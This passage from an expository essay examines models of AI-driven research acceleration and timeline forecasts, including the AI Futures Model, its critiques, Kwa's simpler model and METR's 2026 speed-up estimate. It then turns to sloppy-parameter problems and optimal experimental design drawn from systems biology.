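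So the 49% and the shortfall from 9% to 15% do not contradict each other. Tadepalli asks whether growth would eventually accelerate if efficiency and capability kept responding to research as they have recently. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 already add enough to research for the loop to sustain itself. An explosion in Tadepalli's sense could still happen later even if the loop is too weak now. Both results are fragile, however, because each paper divides software growth by effort growth and gets a number very close to 1. An error of ten or twenty per cent in either rate would put the result on the other side of 1.

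Another difference is that Cunningham's group counts experimental computing power as part of research effort, while Tadepalli's model leaves it out. If Whitfill and Wu's second specification is right, a lack of experiments could prevent an explosion even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.

### Mechanisms that the human record does not test

Some features of automated research, such as delay, would have left little or no trace in past data. Human researchers work at the same speed whether or not a company has released its newest model, but AI researchers improve only when the company has trained a better model and put it to work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of each cycle of training and deployment the generation time, and argues that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

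Li and colleagues proved that any deployment delay, however short, removes the blow-up in a version of the law where each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy. With a delay of three months and r still at 1.39, the total number of doublings software has completed eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If software had completed ten doublings by some date, it would have completed about twenty after another 6.4 months. This is still far faster than exponential growth, but T no longer exists. The record of human research contains no information about the delay, because human effort did not depend on which model a company had deployed.

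A second untested condition is fixed computing power. Companies have increased the computing power used for training throughout the modern history of AI, so their data come from a period when algorithms and hardware improved together. Researchers usually assume that capability depends on the product A × T, where T now stands for training computing power. Cunningham's team offers a deliberately extreme alternative, in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T.

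| Algorithms (A) | Training computing power (T) | A × T | Smaller of A and T, times T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The formulas agree as long as hardware stays ahead of algorithms. If hardware stops growing, the second formula soon reaches a limit, as World3 does once its resources run low. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues provides evidence of such a dependence. It found that many past improvements helped large models much more than small ones, which is why the last row in the table of efficiency estimates was so low. But Cunningham's team points out that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected ever larger computers. If hardware stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for other kinds, and we can learn little from past data about how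 many they would find.

A third mechanism works in the opposite direction. Better AI can raise income, some of which can pay for more chips and research, and progress in one field can help another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. So an r below 1 for software alone would rule out a software intelligence explosion under the simple law, but not a broader acceleration that includes hardware and the economy.

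### How soon would an acceleration become visible?

Data from the early months of automated research might settle the question if past data can't. Li and colleagues modeled progress as separate improvements that arrive at random times, each raising the software level by the same percentage. They calculated how long an ideal observer would need to tell whether the improvements are arriving at a constant average rate or faster and faster because of the feedback loop.

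With the same ε of 0.39 and initial doubling time of 4.5 months, and with each improvement raising the software level by 5%, improvements arrive about every ten days at first. Each one speeds up the arrival of the next by only about 1.9%. A single random waiting time typically differs from its average by about 100%, so a handful of them reveals almost nothing about this speed-up.

The evidence does build up quickly after that. By the n-th improvement, the expected waiting time has shrunk by roughly n times ℓ, where ℓ is the speed-up from each improvement, here 0.019. Squaring these differences and adding them up gives a total that grows with ℓ² · n³. For small speed-ups, the number of improvements needed to keep both kinds of error, a false alarm and a missed acceleration, at 5% is about

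n ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3).

This gives about 45 improvements. The observer reaches that number about 10 months after the start on average, and the average time to blow-up is 17 months. By then software is about nine times better than at the start, and improvements are arriving 2.4 times as often. The table compares other sizes of improvement. The row for 5% comes from the approximate formula, and the other rows are exact results from Li's team.

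| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until then | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 5% | 45 | 9.7 months | 7.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

Many small improvements give earlier warning of a blow-up than a few large ones, because chance differences average out. Large improvements also make the date of the blow-up harder to predict. If each one doubles the software level, the blow-up comes between 9.7 and 31.9 months after the start in 90% of cases, even though every parameter is known exactly.

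Li and colleagues stress that these numbers illustrate the mathematics and do not forecast AI development. Nobody knows how large a typical improvement is, or even what should count as one. Their hypothetical observer also has unrealistic advantages. The observer knows the starting rate and the exact speed-up to test for, sees every improvement as it arrives, and knows that any acceleration began with the first one. An observer who did not know the starting rate would probably need to see about 60% more improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved that figure. If the speed-up could be any positive number, no fixed number of observations would guarantee detection, because a sufficiently weak acceleration looks the same as steady growth.

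The time needed to detect acceleration also depends on the size of the exponents, which is unknown. If λ and β are both halved, r is still 1.39, but each 5% improvement speeds up the next by only about 1%. The observer would then need about 71 improvements, or about 16 months, to detect the acceleration. At 10 months, when the first test would finish on average, the evidence would still be too weak to tell this slower explosion from steady growth.

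## How much do the dates from AI timeline simulators depend on parameters the record leaves open?

Several groups have built simulators to estimate when AI research will be automated, because anyone planning for it needs a date before data from such research exist. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, built one of the most detailed, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It has 33 parameters, and the group states that only some of their values are grounded in data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Changing one of these guesses can move the forecast by two decades.

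### From time horizons to a date

The simulator's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The December 2025 version of the simulator calculates the date of this milestone in four steps.

1. Estimate how effective compute has grown. This is the computing power used to train the best model, multiplied by the efficiency of its software. An algorithm that halves the computing power needed for the same result doubles effective compute.
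2. Plot METR's time horizons against effective compute, using the length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time. Extend the trend until it reaches the horizon that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. This gives the effective compute required.
3. Draw a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The curve has to match today's coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up coding, and reach full automation at the level found in step 2.
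4. Run the simulation forward. Computing power and staff grow along assumed paths, AI coders speed up research, and the resulting software raises effective compute further. The Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches the required level.

The table shows what some of the main parameters rest on.

| Parameter | Basis |
|---|---|
| Present time horizon and its doubling time | METR's tests, plus a judgement about which period to use |
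| Present coding uplift | Staff surveys and experiments, which disagree |
| Growth in computing power and staff | Recent trends, followed by an assumed slowdown |
| Time horizon that an Automated Coder needs | Judgement |
| Whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier | Judgement, supported by a theoretical argument |
| How fast AI gets better at choosing research directions | The speed at which AI passed through the human range on other measures |

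Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one month or one of 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter, or about ten doublings. At four months per doubling, this uncertainty alone could shift the forecast date by more than three years.

### One growth factor, two decades

Another parameter set by judgment describes whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. Thomas Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) that this parameter could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

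A simplified example shows why it matters so much. Suppose the horizon is now 15 minutes, an Automated Coder needs one working year (2,000 hours), and the next doubling will take 4.5 months. It takes 13 doublings to get there. If each doubling takes q times as long as the one before, the total time in months is

T = 4.5 · (1 − q¹³) / (1 − q),

or simply 4.5 · 13 if q is 1.

| Each doubling compared with the last (q) | Time to a one-year horizon |
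|---|---|
| 10% shorter (0.90) | 2.8 years |
| 5% shorter (0.95) | 3.7 years |
| The same (1.00) | 4.9 years |
| 5% longer (1.05) | 6.6 years |
| 10% longer (1.10) | 9.2 years |

A short record constrains q only weakly. If a trend with q = 0.9 and a steady exponential start at the same point and end at the same point six doublings later, they never differ by more than a factor of 1.4 in between. Measurements of recent models are much less precise than that. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide partly because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks.

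A longer record would show the bend more clearly, but it might also mix the effects of several causes. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 in 2025. This could be the start of a trend in which each doubling is faster than the last. Kokotajlo thought it more likely that growth sped up because companies began to use much more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. They can't keep increasing it at that pace, so growth should then fall back towards its earlier rate.

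In December 2025, with Kokotajlo's other settings held fixed, the simulated date for an Automated Coder was 2029 if each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the last, and 2034 if the growth was a steady exponential. A steady exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030. Kokotajlo was unsure whether holding the other settings fixed made sense, because someone who believes in a steady exponential may also mean something different by a time horizon, and so need a different threshold for the Automated Coder.

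### Six curves through eleven points

The group had already argued about this in public. Its earlier timelines model, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, forecast a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. One of the model's two methods extrapolated the 80% time horizon from 15 minutes and assigned about 40% probability to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years whatever its starting value.

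titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, made this objection in June 2025. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both had three parameters and both grew faster than an exponential, and the difference in fit was negligible. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a few months.

titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it. The table gives the date of a superhuman coder under the two thresholds that the model's forecasters had chosen.

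| Story | If a 1.5-month horizon is enough | If it takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* curve, with help from AI research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| A gentler acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | never | never |

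These curves don't all fit equally well. Some need an argument for ignoring the earliest data points, and titotal endorsed none of them. This case is closest to equifinality in Beven's broad sense, which allows unequal fits.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, although one of its own forecasters had estimated that AI assistance made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster.

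The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agreed that people can draw many different lines through the data. It attributed the model's poor results when run backward largely to a bug, and fixing it moved the median by nine months. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's forecasters, all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

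But the group defended the accelerating curve and decided it deserved more weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition. If AI reaches that point with a finite amount of effective compute, the doublings must get faster at some stage. The group also argued that very long tasks share more skills with each other than short ones do, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 years should be easier than going from one minute to two.

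The first argument shows that the trend must bend eventually if AI ever surpasses people at tasks of every length, but not when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and the date depends on both. The group accepts that a sudden jump could replace the smooth acceleration. Its stronger defence is that people already make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, such as whether to start a long degree. The group thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is a better guide to those decisions than intuition alone.

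### New equations, later dates

When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, the median date for full coding automation became three to five years later. The group attributes more of this shift to changes in the modelling than to new evidence. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder was January 2027 in the old model and December 2031 in the new one. The group divided this five-year difference roughly as follows.

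| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI gives less help to research before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Computing power for experiments limits progress | 1 year |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Other parameter estimates | 1 year |

About 0.6 years of the change in the last row came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected. Much of the change in the first row came from the old equations not accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would permanently improve twice as fast.

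An ensemble run through the old equations would not have included this possibility, however wide the forecasters made the parameter ranges. Lifland tried to allow for such errors by adjusting the results. In December 2025 he added about a year and a half to the new model's median, mainly for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. History matching includes a term for the simulator's own error, which has the same purpose and also depends on judgement.

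Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 now gives earlier dates than it first did, although its equations have not changed. The model divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how much effective compute AI needs to automate them, using the human brain as a guide to the amount of training required. With Davidson's original settings, it gave a date of about 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with updated values the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE uses the same approach and adds feedback from the wider economy. Its median settings give 2034.

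### An eight-parameter model

Kwa found the AI Futures Model hard to understand and far too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons, so he built a simpler one with eight parameters. It leaves out time horizons and follows the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f. Software efficiency, S, improves at the rate

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β).

L is the number of human researchers and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ describe the returns to labour and computing power, and β again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The term L/(1 − f) assumes that people concentrate on the tasks AI can't do. If AI does three-quarters of the tasks, people can put four times as much labour into each remaining one, so research labour is in effect four times as large.

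A second equation links automation to effective compute, C · S:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C · S))^v).

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves. f never reaches 100%, so some work always remains for people. Kwa chose this as a conservative assumption, and for the same reason did not build in any acceleration in time horizons. Another simplification is less conservative, because it lets labour and computing power replace each other slightly more easily than in the AI Futures Model.

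Kwa took the parameter ranges from educated guesses, other timeline models and conversations with colleagues. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software is improving fivefold a year and AI can do 25 to 50% of the tasks. The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. In most runs, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

The date depends most on two parameters, β and 1/v. The second measures how slowly automation follows from better AI, and it ranges from 1.5 to 4.2. When 1/v is 3.6, effective compute has to grow 37-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%. In Kwa's sensitivity test, the median date passes 2036 only when 1/v is above 3.6. If the distribution of 1/v is symmetric, about 10% of the runs have values that high.

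The relative importance of labour and computing power has little effect on the date, even though nobody has measured it well. Both inputs grow quickly in the model, so progress is fast whichever matters more. Their relative importance would matter much more for a software intelligence explosion, where computing power stays fixed.

Kwa wanted to test the model on data from before 2026 but thought this was probably not feasible. AI did very little of the research before 2025, and when f is close to zero, the first equation reduces to an ordinary law of human research, with almost no effect from v, the speed of automation. A good fit to those years could therefore support the values of the other exponents while barely constraining v.

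### Parameters drawn separately

Kwa's model produces a range of dates by drawing most of its parameters independently from ranges set by judgment. Independent draws lose the correlations between parameters, and the growth-factor model of rat cells gave precise predictions only because its ensemble kept those correlations.

Applying this to AI timelines is an inference, and it depends on how much relevant data exist. But Kwa's equations make it easy to see what could go wrong. They imply that the research uplift, 1/(1 − f), is

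uplift = 1 + (C · S / E)^v.

The table shows what each combination of the low and high ends of two of the ranges implies about the past and the future. It assumes that effective compute always grows 13-fold a year, which is Kwa's starting rate (fivefold for software times 2.6-fold for computing power). The dates are rough because the growth rate changes over time in the full model.

| Uplift in January 2026 | 1/v | Implied uplift in January 2024 | Years from January 2026 to 99% automation |
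|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.01 | 3.3 |
| 1.33 | 4.2 | 1.10 | 9.3 |
| 2.00 | 1.5 | 1.03 | 2.7 |
| 2.00 | 4.2 | 1.29 | 7.5 |

The last row implies that AI was already making research 29% faster in January 2024. If reliable data showed that the true figure was below 5%, that would rule out both combinations with slow automation, and with them the latest dates. A high uplift in 2026 would also require faster automation than a low uplift would. Drawing the parameters independently imposes neither condition.

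Ignoring correlations made the forecast too wide for the two decaying substances, but it can also make a forecast too narrow. Here, a high present uplift and fast automation both bring the date forward. If the data imply that the two are positively correlated, drawing them independently from the same individual ranges would make the forecast too narrow.

Both simulators use some present-day data. Kwa's runs all start with the same rate of software progress, and the AI Futures Model matches the current uplift and the trend in time horizons. The AI Futures Project also builds in a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. The forecasters specified that correlation themselves rather than getting it from a fit, as in the cell models.

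### Three anchors

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, that change of judgement alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

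By August the group wanted to depend less on time horizons, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift.

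A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Time to Automated Coder |
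|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Present uplift is 4 | 13 months |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | 44 months |

The threshold matters much less here than it does for time horizons, where plausible values differ by years of progress. The main uncertainty is now the present uplift, which researchers can at least try to measure. So far the measurements disagree. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 found an average uplift of 4, while the low end of a METR study was 1.04, though METR considered that study's results too low.

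Exaggeration by staff distorts the estimated doubling time only if the degree of exaggeration changes over time. If staff always report three times the true value of uplift minus 1, the level is wrong, but its growth rate, and therefore the doubling time, is right.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is evidence about the threshold, since coding tests, staff surveys and company revenue are different kinds of data. But each method estimates only that threshold, the effective compute required. The same simulator then converts each estimate into a date, using the same assumptions about computing power, staff and the difficulty of finding ideas. If effective compute grew half as fast as assumed, all three dates would be later.

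The same people also chose the parameters for all three methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing values, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift parameters.

Kwa's result is not independent confirmation either, because he based his model on the AI Futures Model and took some of his ranges from other timeline models. His uplift formula also makes uplift minus 1 grow exponentially whenever effective compute does, which is the central assumption of the group's uplift method.

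The two models still differ in speed. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, Kwa's range for 1/v implies that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's figure of five months is at the fast end of that range. The comparison is rough because his figure covers only coding, while Kwa's covers all AI research.

### A surprise in November

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in the group, had given a speed-up that large by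 November less than a 4% chance.

Lifland's team responded by keeping only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate, much as GLUE rejects parameter sets. Each surviving run keeps its whole parameter set, so the filtering preserves correlations between parameters. The team focused on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the filtered runs, the median was February 2027. The median was later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress.

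The filtered result comes from a small and extreme part of the original distribution, where the density of runs reflects the forecasters' judgement about unlikely cases. Filtering also can't fix the simulator's equations. If they leave out the real cause of the acceleration, the surviving runs may match it for the wrong reason, as the exponential without a ceiling did. Lifland's team tried to explain why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

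Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers computing power for experiments a likely alternative cause of the faster progress. The more of the acceleration computing power explains, the less AI researchers contributed, and the weaker the evidence for a feedback loop that would continue without more hardware.

A similar trade-off exists inside the loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Faster progress means that at least one stage is stronger than Davidson had thought. Someone who doubts that AI has added much labour should conclude that progress now takes less effort than before. The speed-up therefore constrains the combined strength of the stages much better than the strength of any one stage.

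Davidson thinks the speed-up rules out the strongest claims about a shortage of experiments, since extra labour has already accelerated research considerably. A shortage could still begin later, when there is far more AI labour for the same number of chips.

### Which results survive a change of model?

The table collects the main dates. The milestones differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

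| Model | Milestone | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model, original settings | AGI | about 2040 |
| Davidson's model, updated settings | AGI | late 2020s or early 2030s |
| GATE | AGI | 2034 |
| *AI 2027* time-horizon method, corrected | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 or early 2032 |
| Kwa's model | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 |
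| AI Futures Model, filtered in November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | February 2027 |

Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. The more recent results agree, even though their parameters and some of their equations differ greatly. Davidson's original date is the exception, and it depended on values for computing power and algorithms that later data contradicted.

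These forecasts assume, however, that progress does not stall. Kwa's concern is that growth in computing power and staff might slow around 2030 while researchers find neither a new design nor a new way to use extra resources. None of these models can estimate the chance of that from the existing trend, for the same reason that the ceiling of a logistic curve cannot be estimated from its early growth. The models support a conditional forecast that most AI research will be automated by the mid-2030s if the inputs keep growing and continue to produce better AI.

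The exact year is much less reliable. One group's forecasts have moved by several years in both directions within 20 months because of new equations, new data and changes of judgement. Kokotajlo trusted the model even less on takeoff, the period after coding is automated. According to the AI Futures Project, once research was fully automated in the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of AI's research speed-up took about 30% less time than the last. In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved.

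That 20% comes from the ratio of two uncertain parameters, 0.315 and 0.248. If the second were 27% higher, the doublings would no longer slow down, and if it were higher still, they would speed up. They sped up in 38% of the simulations. Kokotajlo thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about the parameter values.

As Tadepalli points out, the AI Futures Model's forecast of general superintelligence also assumes that the step from superhuman AI researchers to AI that surpasses experts in nearly every field is another milestone of AI research. Critics expect that step to depend on slow outside processes, such as collecting data in other fields. METR's findings concern only AI research, so they are not evidence against this view.

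Even the link between the two forecasts is open to doubt. In the simulator, runs with early automation tend to have fast takeoffs, partly because the same parameters strengthen AI's effect on research before and after automation. Kokotajlo suspects that the opposite could be true, because if automation comes late, companies will have far more computing power by then and the takeoff could be extremely fast.

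## Which measurements or simpler models would narrow the forecasts?

Researchers could measure many of the quantities that AI timeline simulators leave to judgement, but some measurements would narrow a forecast far more than others. Researchers can choose between them using optimal experimental design. Before collecting any data, they calculate how much each measurement would reduce the uncertainty, then make the most useful one. Biologists have tried this on models of cell signalling, including the growth-factor model that first showed sloppiness, and they disagree about how far to trust the method.

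### Choosing a measurement for a forecast

The calculation starts from the variance of a prediction, gᵀH⁻¹g, where H is the curvature of the fit and g lists how much the prediction changes with each parameter. For a proposed measurement, let s list how much the measured quantity changes with each parameter, divided by the measurement error. Once someone has made the measurement, the variance of the prediction falls to

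gᵀH⁻¹g − (gᵀH⁻¹s)² / (1 + sᵀH⁻¹s).

The subtracted term is large when the parameter errors that would make the prediction wrong would also show up in the measurement. It does not depend on the result of the measurement, so a computer can compare thousands of candidate measurements in advance.

Casey, Baird and colleagues used this approach in *Optimal experimental design in an EGFR signaling and down-regulation model* to study how cells remove the receptor for epidermal growth factor (EGF) from their surface. A protein called Cbl marks the receptor for removal, and the researchers wanted to know how much Cbl is bound in a complex with two other proteins. The complex is very hard to measure. Their model had 56 unknown constants. Its best fit put more than 12% of the Cbl in the complex at the peak, but the forecast range extended below 4%.

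They found that, of 11 measurable quantities, measuring the active amount of Cdc42, another protein in the complex, would narrow this range most. A single measurement was enough to narrow it significantly. When they allowed 160 measurements of Cdc42, about a dozen early ones provided nearly all the benefit. They then measured Cdc42 in the laboratory and concluded that the complex does hold a significant share of the Cbl.

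The new data hardly changed the uncertainty in the parameters, and 40 of the 60 remained uncertain by a factor of more than 20 in either direction. Measuring the rates at which the complex forms and breaks up, a more obvious choice, made almost no difference in the calculation because the uncertainty came from reactions further upstream.

The formula relies on the ellipsoid approximation, which can be poor in sloppy directions. *Trajectory-oriented Bayesian experiment design versus Fisher A-optimal design* compared a design method based on this approximation with one that uses the full posterior. In a 12-parameter model of transport inside cells, the full-posterior method clearly reduced uncertainty more, in both predictions and parameters. The data came from the model itself, so the comparison did not test how the methods perform when the equations are wrong.

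### Changing one input alone

The kind of data can matter more than the amount. Suppose an AI company's research output is Lᵃ · Eᵇ, where L is research labour and E is computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both inputs have grown about threefold a year. If they always grow at the same rate, even a long record determines only a + b, not a or b separately.

In the table, each yearly measurement of output has an error of about 10%, and the forecaster initially believes that each exponent is 0.5, give or take 0.5. Each entry shows the range of predicted increases in output within one standard deviation of the central estimate.

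| Data | Both inputs rise tenfold | Only labour rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years of joint growth | 9.4 to 10.7 | 1.4 to 7.1 |
| 110 years of joint growth | 9.8 to 10.2 | 1.4 to 7.1 |
| 10 years, plus one trial that doubles labour alone | 9.4 to 10.7 | 2.3 to 4.3 |

Another century of the same data does not narrow the forecast in the last column, but a single trial narrows it considerably. The trial does not narrow the other forecast, which depends only on a + b. Forecasting automated research is like the forecast in the last column, because AI systems would multiply the labour while computing power stayed fixed.

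### Five experiments for 48 parameters

Casey's team designed an experiment to improve one prediction. In *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design*, Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) tried instead to determine all 48 parameters of the growth-factor model. They simulated 164,500 candidate experiments. Each applied a dose of EGF, nerve growth factor or both, and raised or lowered the levels of up to three proteins 100-fold.

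The best single experiment determined 29 of the 48 parameter combinations to within 10%. The researchers then repeatedly added the experiment that best complemented those already chosen, and five experiments were enough to determine all 48 parameters. Even 20 experiments were not enough when the researchers chose them at random or by how well each did on its own, because the experiments had to complement each other. Eight simpler experiments, each with at most two altered proteins, determined 47 parameters.

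Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna replied in *Comment on “Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design”* that part of the improvement came from having far more data. According to Transtrum (2017), in the lecture *Optimal Experimental Design*, the original study had 68 data points for a few of the molecules, with assumed errors of 20%. The five simulated experiments measured every molecule at 100 time points with errors of 10%, giving about 200 times as many measurements. That many more measurements of the same kind, with errors half as large, would shrink every uncertainty by a factor of √(200 × 4), or about 28.

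The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, though, because 20 random experiments supplied four times as much data as the five chosen ones and did worse. Transtrum accepts that Apgar's main conclusions still hold, and notes that the model remained sloppy, with eigenvalues spread over five powers of ten. In *Reply to Comment on “Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty”*, Hagen, Apgar and colleagues (2011) maintained that the parameters are knowable in principle and that large uncertainties depend on the choice of experiments.

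Apgar's calculation assumed that the equations were right. White and colleagues dropped that assumption by using a 70-parameter model in place of the real system. The 48-parameter model lost its predictive power after they fitted it to the five experiments. Under those experiments, about 60 parameter combinations of the 70-parameter model had effects larger than the measurement noise, and the 48-parameter model could not reproduce them all.

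They measured the damage with a number f, the size of the model's own error relative to the measurement noise:

f = √(χ²/(M − N) − 1),

where χ² is the total squared error, M the number of data points and N the number of parameters. A value well below 1 means that the errors in the equations hardly matter. For the growth-factor model it was 3.7. For the DNA-repair model, which they fitted to real data, f rose from 0.76 with the original 19 experiments to 2.0 with 35.

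Transtrum's lecture derives a rough limit from this. Suppose each eigenvalue is r times the one before, and the details missing from the model would continue the same sequence. If λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue in the model, the missing ones add up to λ₀ · r/(1 − r). To keep f below 1, this total must be less than M − N, so

λ₀ < (M − N) · (1 − r)/r.

With 30 more data points than parameters and r = 1/3, λ₀ cannot exceed 60. The worst-determined combination then has an uncertainty of at least 1/√60, or about 13%. Experiments that reduced the uncertainty below this limit would also reveal the details missing from the model, and the model would no longer fit the data.

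The two groups' results are compatible, because well-chosen experiments can determine the parameters of a correct model but can also produce data that an approximate model cannot fit. The approach of Casey's team is better suited to someone who wants a forecast, since it needs fewer new experiments and does not try to determine most of the parameters. A failed fit is useful to someone who wants to know whether the equations are right, because the badly fitted curves show where to look for the missing mechanism. Gutenkunst and colleagues suggest in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology* testing a model's assumptions by checking predictions that it makes with little uncertainty.

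### Removing parameters

Another response to loose parameters is to remove them. In 2014, Mark Transtrum and Peng Qiu published a systematic way to do this, the manifold boundary approximation method. It uses the edges of the model manifold, the surface of all the outputs a model can produce. At an edge, some parameters have gone to zero or infinity, and the equations become simpler.

In one example, a chemical reaction has the rate V·S/(K + S), where S is the concentration of the starting material. The true values are V = 100 and K = 50, and the data cover only concentrations up to 1, with errors of 5%.

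1. Choose the outputs that the simpler model has to preserve. *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems* (2015) puts this decision first, because every approximation discards something. Here the outputs are the reaction rates at concentrations up to 1.
2. Fit the model and use the Fisher information matrix to find the sloppiest direction. In this case V and K rise together. Raising both by 10% changes the rate at S = 1 by about 0.2%, while raising V alone changes it by 10%.
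3. Follow the straightest path across the manifold in that direction until it reaches an edge. Georgia Tech's *Model reduction by MBAM (manifold boundary approximation method)* describes this as travelling along the canyons of the cost surface. Near the edge, V and K both race towards infinity, but their ratio stays close to 2.
4. Rewrite the model so that a single combination goes to zero at the edge. With k = V/K, the rate becomes k·S/(1 + S/K), and the vanishing combination is 1/K.
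5. Set that combination to zero. The rate is now k·S, with one parameter instead of two.
6. Refit the simpler model to the chosen outputs, and repeat the steps until removing another parameter would spoil the fit.

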